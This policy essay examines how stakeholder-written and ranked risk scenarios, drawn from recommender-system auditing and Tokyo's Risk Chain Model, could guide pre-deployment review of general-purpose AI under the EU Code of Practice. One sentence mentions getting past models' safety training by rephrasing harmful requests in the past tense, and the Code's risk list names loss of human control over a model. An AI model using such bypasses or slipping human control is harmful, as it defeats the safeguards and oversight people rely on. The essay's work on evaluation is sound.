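# Using stakeholder-ranked risk scenarios in the pre-deployment review of general-purpose AI

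## What a pre-deployment review and a risk scenario are

A pre-deployment review assesses an AI model's risks before the model is released. The developer's own staff can carry it out, or outsiders with early access, and the results inform the decision whether to release the model and on what terms. No review can test for everything that might go wrong, so someone has to choose what to test. One method, used in social media auditing, is to ask people with a stake in a system to describe concrete ways it could hurt someone and then rank those descriptions. The auditors test the highest-ranked ones. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) sets out a full procedure of this kind for recommender systems, the software that picks the next post or video for users of platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. Those systems were already in use, whereas a model under pre-deployment review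 has no single purpose and usually has no users outside the company that made it.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries, contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones.

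A program that identifies animal species from photographs is narrow. Its developer knows that the input is a photograph and the output is the name of a species, and knows more or less what can go wrong, such as someone picking up a venomous snake that the program misidentified as harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model Anthropic released in 2025, is general-purpose. It can summarise a contract or write software, and the same model can be used in a tutoring service, a law firm's search tool and a customer help line. Anthropic cannot know in advance all the products that will use it.

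The way developers make these models adds to the difficulty. Engineers train a neural network, a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, on a very large body of data until its outputs fit a mathematical objective, rather than writing rules for each task. The species program probably learned from data too, but it can only answer with a name from a list. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so its developer has to test it to find out what it can do, and some of its abilities are unexpected. The objective also only loosely matches what the developer wants. As Bengio and colleagues point out, training a model to predict the next word only partly amounts to training it to be accurate and helpful.

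Wide use is also a reason to look for faults early. When many products run on one model, a flaw in it can appear in all of them, and repairing the flaw after release disrupts everyone who depends on the model.

### What a review can decide

A review can end in release, delay, or release with added safeguards. In 2025, for example, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A safeguard can be technical, such as a filter on the model's answers, or it can be a condition of release. Developers can open the model to a small group first, or keep it on their own servers, where they can cut off users who abuse it.

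Safety concerns can also delay a release. OpenAI halted the roll-out of one new model over such concerns, and the Science Media Centre published British scientists' comments in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Sometimes a review leads to repairs instead. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that testers at two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

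Outside testers can inform these decisions without having the power to make them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator, that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to a model before release, and that the UK lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment. Access can also depend on politics in other countries. According to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but had dropped that request by October 2026.

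A review can begin before a model is finished. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reports that OpenAI will allow outside assessments during training, though the company named no partner and set no terms of access. Early testing would leave more room to act on a bad result, but the model may still change after it is tested.

### Why a review has to choose

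Time is the most obvious limit on a pre-deployment review. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators usually get days with a model rather than weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

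Suppose, for illustration, that a proper test of one risk takes two people two days, or four person-days. A team of six with four working days has 24 person-days, enough for six tests. If the team starts from a list of 60 risks, it will leave 54 untested, so the order of the list matters a great deal. With 20 working days, the same team could run 30 tests, which would still leave half the risks untested.

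With more time, evaluators could run more and better tests. They could design tests for the particular model, run them again and fix the ones that don't work properly, and so miss fewer dangerous abilities. But someone at the developer has to supervise the longer evaluation, and the release may be delayed. Bengio and colleagues note that a firm that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival.

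So the shortage is partly a matter of will. A law or a more patient company could ease it but not end it, because the uses of a general-purpose model have no natural limit. Researchers have got past models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, which a test with present-tense requests would miss. In a medical setting, models that did well on benchmarks (standardised tests of performance) still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers when researchers looked across more than 300,000 real interactions, which nobody could run before release.

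### Audits and who does them

An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated questions or criteria. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define audits more strictly in *AI auditing*, for which they collected 341 academic studies and examples from journalism, government and other fields. They require that the examiners be separate from the engineers who built the system, and that the purpose be accountability, so that the findings can have consequences for someone. Under this definition, a development team's tests of its own model are useful but do not count as an audit.

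Brundage and colleagues instead distinguish evaluation, which measures a property of a model or a company, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a stated amount of computing power. They define an audit as a systematic process that uses both kinds of evidence to give others grounds for confidence. At the end of 2025, they judged that full audits of leading AI developers did not yet exist. Most outside testing before release is therefore evaluation, often of one or two dangerous abilities, and an audit method used at this stage would have to accommodate that testing.

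Audits come in three forms, depending on the auditor's relation to the developer. Meßmer and Degeling give examples that show what each is good for.

In a first-party audit, the developer examines its own system. For example, when Twitter introduced an algorithmically sorted timeline in 2016, it kept a control group of users off it. Twitter compared this group with users who had the sorted timeline and found that the sorting amplified mainstream right-wing posts. Only Twitter could have withheld the feature from some of its users. But a company may investigate less thoroughly, or be less willing to publish, when the findings could hurt it.

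A second-party audit is an audit by a paid contractor. A fairness audit of hiring software from Pymetrics, a human resources company, nearly fits this definition. Pymetrics gave the researchers inside access and funding. Critics later objected to the funding and to the audit's narrow technical scope.

In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the developer. For example, the German organisation AlgorithmWatch and its partners asked volunteers to donate data on what YouTube recommended to them around the 2021 federal election. They didn't need YouTube's permission, but they had to rely on whoever volunteered, who were not a representative sample of the public.

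Birhane and colleagues divide auditors into only two categories, internal and external, and count paid contractors as internal. This is sensible, because a contract with the audited company can limit an auditor's independence.

The third form is almost absent before release. Outsiders can't open public accounts on an unreleased model or collect data donated by volunteers, so they can test it only if the developer gives them access, usually under an individually negotiated, confidential contract. Brundage and colleagues still call this third-party assessment. Under the stricter definition, a public institute or research group that takes no fee but signs an access agreement doesn't fit the second form or quite fit the third, so "outside evaluator" is a safer name for it.

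### The stages of an audit

An audit, such as one of software that screens job applications, tends to pass through four stages, whoever does it. Birhane and colleagues call these harms discovery, standards identification, performance analysis, and communication and advocacy.

1. The auditors find out what to audit for. Rejected applicants may complain that the software turns away older people, or the auditors may suspect it themselves.
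2. They settle what would count as acceptable. One standard for hiring is the four-fifths rule, under which the software should select applicants from any group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group.
3. They test. If the software passes 30 per cent of younger applicants and 18 per cent of older ones, the ratio is 60 per cent and the software fails.
4. They report the result to the company, a regulator or the public, and may press for a change.

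Ranking the scenarios is part of the first stage and determines what the auditors examine. Careful work later cannot make up for a bad choice of scenarios. For example, a flawless test for age discrimination will not reveal that the software also rejects people with gaps in their careers. Ranking does not replace the second stage, because people may agree that a scenario should rank first and still disagree about how often it may happen before the developer should hold back the model.

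Who takes part in this first stage also matters. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses, regulates, studies or is affected by a model, including people who never use it. The last group is easy to forget. When someone uses an image generator to make a fake sexual picture of a classmate, the classmate is harmed without ever having been a customer. Bengio and colleagues class this as a market failure because neither the developer nor the user bears the harm, which gives the developer less reason to spend money on preventing it.

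### From hazard to risk scenario

In risk assessment, hazard, harm and risk mean different things, although people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. A shop floor can illustrate the differences.

A cleaner mops the entrance of a shop each morning before it opens. The mopping is a hazard, meaning an event or activity that could cause harm. The harm is the injury or loss, such as a customer's broken hip. On most mornings the hazard causes no harm. The risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so it can change while the hazard stays the same. If the owner lays a rubber mat over the wet tiles, a fall becomes less likely, though a broken hip would be just as bad. If a clinic for elderly patients opens next door, a fall becomes more likely and would probably cause a worse injury.

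A risk scenario describes who is harmed, how, and through which part or behaviour of the system, in enough detail to be tested. For a shop, a scenario might be that an eighty-year-old woman who walks with a stick comes in at one minute past eight, while the tiles are still wet and the warning sign is in the cupboard, and she slips and breaks her hip. "Customers might get hurt" would be too vague for an inspector to test, but she can test this scenario by going in at eight, measuring how slippery the tiles are and checking whether the sign is out.

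Because the scenario is so precise, it leaves out the child who runs in at noon and slips on spilt juice, and the delivery driver who trips over the new mat. Each needs a separate scenario. A single hazard can produce a page of scenarios, so a method built on them soon needs a way to rank them.

"The model may give bad medical advice" is too vague to be useful. A risk scenario describes a specific case, such as a parent asking a pharmacy's chat assistant, in a language rare in the model's training data, how much fever medicine to give a toddler, and the assistant replying with an adult dose. A tester can put that question to the model in thirty languages and count the wrong doses.

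### The question and its four assumptions

Scenarios that stakeholders have written and ranked might help guide the review of a general-purpose model before its release. This would give people outside the company a say in what gets tested and leave a record of why some risks were tested and others were not. But the method will only work if four assumptions hold, at least roughly.

This approach assumes that people can describe the risks as testable scenarios. That is easier for a recommender system, where they can point to a particular feed on a particular app, than for an unreleased model, where they have to imagine both the product and the harm, as with the pharmacy's assistant. Some of the most serious worries about AI may not fit into a scenario about one person and one event.

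Coverage is the share of important risks that the list of scenarios includes. Stakeholders can rank only the risks that somebody thought of, and the people who know a community's problems best may know little about what a new model can do.

The method also assumes that the ranking is meaningful. Ranking scenarios requires people to weigh likely small harms against unlikely large ones, often with little evidence about either. When several groups rank the same list differently, someone must combine their rankings into one.

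The fourth assumption, access, is that the right people can join the process, learn enough about the model to judge it, and affect the outcome. This may be the hardest assumption to meet before release, because the developer controls nearly everything that outsiders can learn about the model. Even professional evaluators may get less than a week with it, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

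## How stakeholders define and rank scenarios before an audit

The Digital Services Act, a European Union law from 2022, requires very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create. These are large-scale risks to society, and the Act lists four kinds: illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, damage to elections and public debate, and damage to people's health and wellbeing. Auditors can look for some of these directly, for example by comparing uploads with a database of known child abuse images. Damage to public debate is so broad that it is much harder to know where to begin. Meßmer and Degeling published their procedure in February 2023 because the Act gave auditors no such starting point. They feared that the result would otherwise be "audit-washing", their term for platforms using weak audits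 to make their practices look legitimate.

The procedure has four steps. First, the auditors study the platform and bring together a group of stakeholders. Second, the group writes risk scenarios and ranks them. Third, the auditors choose and carry out measurements for the scenarios they have selected. Fourth, they interpret the results and write a report. Platform staff, paid contractors and independent researchers can all use the procedure. It is also meant for the assessments that the Act requires before platforms launch some new features, but the worked examples all concern platforms that millions of people were already using.

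### Studying the platform and choosing the stakeholders

The auditors start by finding out what the company is trying to achieve, who uses the platform, what kind of media it carries and which separate products it contains. TikTok, for example, sells advertising, so it tries to maximize its daily users and the time they spend on it. Its users are young, so harm to minors is more likely than on some other platforms. It has several recommenders, including separate ones for the "For You" feed, the page of accounts a user follows and search suggestions. Different teams often run such products, and the products may behave differently, so "TikTok's algorithm" is too vague a target for an audit.

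Meßmer and Degeling then name four groups of stakeholders. The platform group should include developers, policy staff, user-experience specialists, in-house researchers and the integrity team, which works on user safety. The second group, users and civil society, includes ordinary users, people who can speak for affected groups, and organisations that have investigated platforms for years. The third group is researchers, and should include some who know the harm, such as a psychologist who studies self-harm, and some who know how to audit software. The fourth group includes legal experts and independent contractors, who may bring auditing experience from fields such as finance.

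Representatives of affected groups, users, civil society and researchers must take part in every audit, whoever runs it. Second- and third-party audits should also include regulators, lawmakers and outside audit experts. Litigators are especially useful in third-party audits because they know how to take a platform to court.

Without platform staff, the auditors may lack basic facts, such as which data the developers used to train a recommender. Companies usually offer outsiders their public policy staff, who tend not to know such things. But involving company staff may compromise the audit's independence. Meßmer and Degeling let the auditors decide whether to involve them, and ask that the company at least supply data through public channels.

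They also want auditors to consider people beyond the platform's users, and suggest a checklist for each systemic risk to remind them whom to invite. However, they set no minimum number of participants and no rule for choosing who speaks for a group, so an auditor could meet the requirements with a handful of friendly people. Even so, the procedure requires more than the law does. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) note in *Doing Audits Right?* that the Act's audits make no provision for public participation.

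### Turning a systemic risk into a scenario

The question of whether TikTok harms its users' mental health is too broad to test. The group can start by separating users with a long-standing mental illness, users in a temporary crisis, and users with neither. It also needs to separate the kinds of harm. A run of distressing videos may harm a user in a crisis, and so may hours of scrolling that replace time with friends. These are separate scenarios because an auditor would have to look at what the user watches for the first and how long she stays on the app for the second.

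To make scenarios comparable, Meßmer and Degeling give each one the same five parts. The table shows these parts for a scenario they based on a Wall Street Journal investigation of TikTok.

| Part | What the group writes down | TikTok example |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party | The person, group or organisation that suffers the harm | An individual user |
| Characteristics | Whatever makes this party more likely to suffer it | Early twenties, in a personal crisis |
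| Harm | What the party experiences | Sees far too many videos that describe or show self-harm |
| Platform involvement | The part of the platform that contributes | The recommender system of the "For You" feed |
| Macro impact | The wider effect on society | A worse mental health crisis among young adults |

In the full scenario, the recommender behind the "For You" feed shows a young adult in a temporary crisis far too many videos about self-harm. This may worsen the mental health crisis among young adults in general.

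Before any audit, research already supported the idea that people in a crisis are vulnerable, and the Journal had found that TikTok's feed could lead users into long runs of depressing videos. Auditors have to find out whether that vulnerability and such a feed together damage someone's mental health.

Macro impact is the hardest part to test. An auditor may prove that videos about suicide spread widely and still not know whether they made anyone ill. Political polarisation, for example, could come from algorithms feeding people more and more of the same content (the "filter bubble" theory) or from people seeking out the like-minded (the "echo chamber" theory). Researchers have to exclude users' own preferences when testing for filter bubbles but study them when testing for echo chambers. Auditors could not work out which test to run from a scenario that only mentioned polarisation.

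Changing one part of the template produces a new scenario. The affected party might be an activist who posts encouraging videos about living with mental illness, and the harm might be that TikTok hides those videos without telling the activist. Stricter filtering of videos about self-harm, a remedy for the first scenario, could also hide the activist's videos. A group that lists both scenarios is less likely to recommend a remedy for one that makes the other worse.

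### High priority and normal priority

The group then ranks its scenarios. Under the Act, platforms must consider severity and probability. Some risk assessors give each a number and multiply the two. On scales from 1 to 5, a severity of 4 and a probability of 2 gives a score of 8.

Meßmer and Degeling reject this. They argue that putting a number on something like the loss of a person's self-esteem is too subjective, and even borderline cynical, and that nobody can objectively determine how likely such a harm is. (Numerical scores have other faults too.)

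Stakeholders sort scenarios into "high" and "normal" priority. There is no "low" category because the scenarios concern matters such as threats to fundamental rights, which they think are never low priority. If the scenarios differ very widely, the group can add a "very high" category. To rank a scenario, the group considers how many people the harm would affect, whether it is irreversible, how it could be remedied, and whether the platform already has measures against it.

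In one of two worked cases, a recommender spreads posts that advertise chemicals as medicine, and a young adult with mental health problems swallows the chemicals and is poisoned. The scenario gets high priority because the harm is severe and irreversible, even though few people may do this and those who do bear some of the responsibility.

In the other case, advertisers target people who feel insecure about their bodies but have no mental illness, showing them images of unhealthy and unattainable bodies. The effects can be serious for someone who sees such advertisements constantly. Meßmer and Degeling nevertheless give the scenario normal priority, because the underlying norms come from society and users see the same images in other media. On a platform for fashion or adult content, they say, the same scenario might well deserve high priority.

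The second judgement is reasonable, but it depends on how much the platform adds to a harm that exists anyway, which is not one of the four factors. The factors also have no weights. Body-image advertising reaches far more people than fake medicine does, so a group that cared most about how many people are reached could rank the two cases the other way round without breaking any rule. The procedure has no rule for settling disagreements within the group either.

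The ranking is also coarse, so the auditors still have to decide which scenarios to test, and their money, technical skills and organisational focus influence that decision. In the earlier example, the team has 60 risks and time for six tests. If the stakeholders give 25 scenarios high priority, the team still has to pick six of them. Unless the stakeholders take part in that choice too, they influence only which scenarios the auditors choose from.

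### Choosing how to test

Auditors can test a scenario on a platform in many ways. Those with inside access can read the code or examine the training data. Outsiders can ask volunteers to donate data, study published documents, collect public posts automatically (scraping), or create sock puppets, which are fake accounts run by a program that imitates a person. Meßmer and Degeling cite Muhammad Haroon and colleagues, who trained 100,000 sock puppets on YouTube by having each watch 100 videos of one political leaning. YouTube's recommendations led the accounts, especially the right-leaning ones, to biased and increasingly radical videos.

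Surveys are better for finding out what people experience than what an algorithm does. Daniel Klug and colleagues interviewed TikTok creators about how they thought the algorithm worked, but had to check the answers against scraped data. Degeling, Meßmer and Hohlfeld (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems. An Overview Of Existing Audits, Risk Assessments and Studies*, point out that not every method can measure every risk. Several of these methods also need a platform with many users, which an unreleased model doesn't have.

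The auditors also have to decide which part of the platform to examine. In the scenario of the young adult in a crisis, that part is the algorithm that fills the feed. In another scenario it might be a button, such as the one for reporting a video, which TikTok placed under "share", where a user might not think to look for it.

A team usually has more ideas for measurements than it can carry out, so it also ranks them by detectability and difficulty. Detectability is how well a measurement can pick up the parts of the scenario, such as the harm to the individual, the behaviour of the recommender or the wider effect on society. Difficulty covers the cost of the measurement and how hard it is to get representative, reproducible results.

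For the scenario of the young adult in a crisis, Meßmer and Degeling compare three measurements. One is to count the self-harm videos on TikTok. Someone inside the company could use the data on every video uploaded in a week, while an outsider could spend 30 days scraping the search results for related terms. Either way, people would probably have to label videos by hand to decide which ones count as self-harm content. The count would show how much of this content there is, but not whether the recommender promotes it to anyone.

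Sock puppet accounts test the recommender more directly. The auditors could register accounts as adults aged 18 to 25 and have them scroll for an hour a day, pause on videos about depression and search for related topics to see how quickly the feed adapts. But they would first have to define how many such videos are too many. Realistic accounts take a lot of work, and because TikTok keeps changing, the same test may give a different result later. The auditors would also learn little about the harm to individuals, because no real person would be using the accounts.

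A survey of 1,000 regular users could cover that harm and perhaps provide some information about the wider effects. Getting a representative sample would be difficult because young adults may be hard to reach through existing survey panels.

Meßmer and Degeling conclude that the video count and the survey together could already be enough. This is a strange choice, because the scenario is about what the recommender does, and of the three measurements only the sock puppets would observe its behaviour directly. The other two might establish that TikTok carries many self-harm videos and that users in a crisis feel worse, without showing whether the feed recommended those videos to those users. The example also exposes a gap in the ranking of measurements, which doesn't settle how to weigh detectability against difficulty. When the most informative test is also one of the hardest, the auditors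 have to decide for themselves how much effort the extra information is worth.

### Reporting the results

The auditors judge how far the results support the scenario and recommend changes to the platform. They also record who took part, how the group developed and ranked its scenarios, which measurements it considered and why it chose the ones it used, so that readers can see what the audit left out.

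The record also matters when someone repeats the audit. Suppose a platform responds to a finding about self-harm videos by banning certain hashtags. An auditor who counts those hashtags again will see an improvement, even if users have moved to new ones. If the original scenario is on record, a later auditor can test the same harm in another way. Meßmer and Degeling also want platforms to publish the scenarios they test in their internal assessments, which would let outsiders check the choice of risks as well as the results.

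### A trial on TikTok

Meßmer and Degeling thank the participants of a workshop for testing the process but do not report what happened there. They and three colleagues at Interface, the Berlin think tank formerly called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, later tested it more fully by auditing TikTok. *TikTok's Impact on Consumer Rights* (Hohlfeld, Hess and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results.

In the researchers' scenario, TikTok users in Germany aged 18 to 25 see misleading advertisements in the "For You" feed, overspend or run into hidden costs, and end up with little trust in consumer protection. The researchers left out minors, who often can't get a credit card and are subject to partly different laws. They limited the audit to Germany so they could understand the language and context of the videos. With two partner organisations, they combined a representative survey with semi-automated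 tests of the app.

Users guessed that about half of posts were advertisements or product recommendations. In the tests, about 39 per cent were. Roughly half of these were paid advertisements, and the other half came from accounts that were selling something without paying TikTok. Of the users surveyed, 35 per cent had bought a product after seeing it on TikTok. Most of these buyers were satisfied, but 62 per cent had had at least one bad experience, 28 per cent had overspent because of unclear prices and 16 per cent had fallen into debt. Of all respondents, 65 per cent thought that consumers lacked adequate protection on TikTok.

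Hohlfeld and colleagues called the risk "normal". Shopping through TikTok seemed slightly riskier than online shopping in general, but within the average range. They also said that the foreseeable harm would be high if nobody acted, and that the findings left them ambivalent.

The trial shows that auditors can find evidence on each part of a scenario of this form. Combining methods worked well because the researchers could check users' beliefs about their feeds against the tests. But to link an advertisement to a debt, they had to rely largely on what buyers told them.

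The trial is a weak test of ranking by stakeholders. Users contributed through the survey and focus groups, but Hohlfeld and colleagues say they chose consumer protection as the topic themselves because debates about systemic risk often neglect it. They also use "normal" to rate the finished results, whereas in the 2023 procedure it is a priority that the group assigns before testing. In their summary, they don't compare the trial with another audit method, so it is hard to tell whether a different way of choosing what to test would have led them to a more serious problem.

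The process was also slow. The publications listed on Interface's *TikTok Audit* page date from September 2023 to June 2024, and the researchers spent three months just analysing the data. Most of that work went into one scenario. An outside evaluator with less than a week before a model's release would need a much faster process.

The audits that the Digital Services Act requires have been less thorough. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), a commentary on most of the first round of reports, criticizes them for limited testing, shallow treatment of systemic risk and a surprising reluctance to test recommender systems. Meßmer and Degeling had predicted in 2023 that auditors would mainly check whether a platform had assessed its risks, and pay less attention to how well it had done so.

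### The Risk Chain Model

A research group at the University of Tokyo Institute for Future Initiatives developed a related method, the Risk Chain Model, for organisations that build or run an AI service. The institute's *Risk Chain Model (RCModel) Guide Ver 1.0* (2021) sets out five steps.

1. The participants state what the service should achieve, including social aims such as fairness.
2. They write scenarios in which the service would fail to achieve this, and discuss with stakeholders which ones matter most.
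3. For each important scenario, they trace how different factors combine to produce the harm. This is the risk chain.
4. They choose controls, meaning measures that reduce the risk, along the chain.
5. They decide who is responsible for each control.

The factors and controls belong to three layers. The first is the AI system, which includes the model, its data and the computers it runs on. The second is the service provider, the organisation that offers the service, with its rules and procedures. The third is the users, including how well they understand the service and what they do with it. Most chains cross layers, because the Tokyo group thought a model alone could rarely deal with every serious risk.

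The University of Tokyo Institute for Future Initiatives' *Risk Assessment & Control Coordination for AI services* presents the case of a system that helps doctors find early cancer. While a doctor examines the inside of the body with a small camera (an endoscopy), the system highlights suspicious places on the screen. The doctor makes the final judgement. The case's 13 risk scenarios come from three aims: to detect cancer early, to work well with doctors and to meet the social responsibilities of a medical institution. In one scenario, the doctor trusts the system too much and overlooks a disease that it cannot recognise. In another, the system raises too many false alarms and patients have unnecessary tests.

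The chain for a cancer missed through poor accuracy begins with the developers, who must train the model to be accurate enough. The IT department keeps logs of its use. If accuracy falls, the service provider investigates the cause and requests retraining. If the retraining takes too long, the doctors go back to examining patients without the system, as they have agreed in advance. Another chain, for interference in the images, starts with someone cleaning the camera properly.

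Meßmer and Degeling's procedure is mainly for finding out whether a harm occurs and whether the platform contributes to it. The Risk Chain Model is mainly for preventing harm, and its scenarios can be much less detailed. In the guide's example of recruitment software, a single line about unfair results for a particular group is enough. The example's 16 scenarios also include excessive operating costs, which a rejected applicant would probably not rank highly. They are included because the scenarios are based on the aims of the service, which are largely the provider's. The guide also gives less help with ranking. Stakeholders discuss how each scenario would affect the aims, but the guide has no set priority levels and no list of factors like Meßmer and Degeling's.

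The Risk Chain Model is closer in timing to a pre-deployment review. The Tokyo group recommends using it during development or an early trial, with the necessary controls in place before anyone uses the service. But by then the participants know what the service is for. In the cancer case, they know the type of camera and which department will keep the logs. A company about to release a general-purpose model doesn't know most of the organisations that will build services on it, so it could fill in the first layer but would have to guess at the other two.

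By February 2023 the group had published 12 worked examples of how to plan controls, covering cases such as a driverless bus, an unstaffed shop and software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Someone would have to follow a service after its launch to know whether the controls reduce harm.

### Citizens try the Risk Chain Model

Between May and September 2022, 13 residents, workers and students used the Risk Chain Model in a workshop in Kashiwa-no-ha, a district of Kashiwa, Japan. They formed three groups, and each designed a service that used AI cameras in the streets. One group wanted to recommend dog-walking routes that would help dog owners and people who dislike dogs avoid stressful encounters with each other. Another wanted to map how much people were enjoying local events. The third planned public screens showing good and bad things about the neighbourhood.

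The participants attended three days of lectures, one of them on the Risk Chain Model, and members of the Tokyo team advised them as they worked. To find controls, they played the roles of the AI system, the service provider and the users, and could choose from 47 cards with suggestions.

The groups identified 20 risk scenarios: five for the dog-walking service, nine for the event map and six for the screens. Some came from the participants' own lives, such as when pet owners in the dog-walking group thought of allergies and of dogs meeting children on the recommended routes. Others came from the experts. A researcher in AI governance pointed out that the routes would go out of date when streets changed, and a data scientist explained that someone could invisibly tamper with the images to make an event look dull.

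This is encouraging for anyone who wants to involve the public before a launch, because the participants wrote scenarios for services that existed only as prototypes. It also suggests that laypeople and experts notice different things. But the evidence is thin. Members of the group behind the model did the evaluation, which was qualitative and included no comparison with experts working alone or with citizens working without the method. The participants also had several months, and they were considering services they had invented themselves for streets they knew well.

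## Who chooses the risks tested in current pre-deployment reviews

As of late 2026, lawmakers, officials and developers' own specialists choose the risks that reviewers test before a release. None of the main rules in Europe or the United States requires a developer to ask the public to rank risks. The rules differ in how much of the choice they fix in advance, and so in how much of it others can influence.

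### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It uses that term more narrowly than the Digital Services Act does. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products that use these models.

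A company can show that it meets this duty by following a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. The relevant part is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that summer, but Meta refused. The independent experts who led the drafting said on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties.

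Before releasing a model, a company that has signed must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and go through the steps again. Four risks are on every company's list:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
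- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on a power grid.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The drafters settled on these four risks after several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and independent experts. A company that signs can't drop one on the grounds that it seems far-fetched.

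The company has to look for any other risks itself. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples in the Code include major accidents, discrimination, damage to public mental health and the concentration of power. The company must also consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including any serious incidents. Then it checks each possible risk against the legal definition of a systemic risk and considers features such as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

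That definition may exclude many risks, such as the pharmacy's chat assistant getting a toddler's dose wrong. A weaker model would probably make this mistake more often, so the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced capabilities. A company could reasonably leave it out, even though public health is one of the five types, and even if parents across Europe ranked it first.

### From scenarios to a decision

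For each risk on its list, the company must write scenarios in which the risk could become real. This resembles the method of Meßmer and Degeling, but the instructions are much less detailed. Samwald and colleagues provide no template like the five-part one for TikTok and ask only for "appropriate" scenarios, leaving their number and level of detail to the company.

The scenarios help determine how rigorously testers test the model. Suppose a company writes two scenarios about cyber offence, one in which a teenager attacks a school and another in which a criminal gang with its own programmers attacks an electricity company. The Code requires testers to be at least as good as the attackers in the scenario at getting dangerous work out of the model. The gang would give the model extra tools and let it try many times, so the testers must do the same. A company that wrote only the teenager scenario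 might miss dangers that appear only when a more capable attacker uses the model.

A stakeholder ranking would fit best when companies decide which scenarios to write for each risk and how much work to put into them. People who run hospitals and power stations could help with those decisions. Companies don't have to rank the risks against each other, because they must analyse every risk on the list.

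The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high". To decide whether a risk is acceptable, it usually defines tiers of capability. For cyber offence, the first tier might be a model that helps a skilled attacker work faster, and the second a model that carries out a whole attack by itself. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. The company writes these criteria itself, and it may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable under them.

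Finally, the company sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The public sees at most a summary. The report describes how the company identified the risks, what the tests showed, why the company thinks the remaining risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office must normally have the report by the day of release, though a company acting in good faith may send an interim version and take up to 15 more working days to submit the full report.

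Outside evaluators also take part, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. They test the risks, but the Code gives them no right to choose which risks are listed. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is a suitable period for most evaluations, which is far longer than outside evaluators usually get.

### What the Code says about civil society and laypeople

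The clearest reference to the public is in the Code's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that set out its principles. In one recital, the companies recognise the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives of civil society, academia, and other relevant stakeholders" to understand how a model affects people. Another mentions cooperation with stakeholders whom the model is likely to affect.

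These recitals don't require anyone to hold a consultation. They only help to interpret the numbered commitments and measures, which contain the companies' promises. One measure lets a company use "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods" when it gathers general information about a risk. But these are the last of eight examples, after web searches, literature reviews and interviews with experts, and the company can choose among them. It could keep its promises without speaking to any member of the public, provided its other research was appropriate to the risk.

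A company's model report must state whether input from outsiders informed the decision to go ahead. A company that consulted no outsiders would therefore have to tell the AI Office so, which may be slightly embarrassing.

A ranking by stakeholders would carry more weight if the AI Office published or endorsed it. When a signatory company compiles its list of risks, it must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, from a scientific panel of independent experts, and from other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. Signatories would therefore have to consider the ranking, though they could still disagree with it.

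The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, could organise a stakeholder ranking of risk scenarios. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that at its second meeting, on 16 November, the Forum elected one co-chair from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company. Its members also discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for their advice. Ranking scenarios about AI companions would be a manageable first project, and members who represent users would probably have plenty to say.

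### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's chairs had backed a call to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100.

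The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, companies whose models pose systemic risks received additional questions about their duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, which could alert it to neglected risks, although complaints usually come after the harm has occurred.

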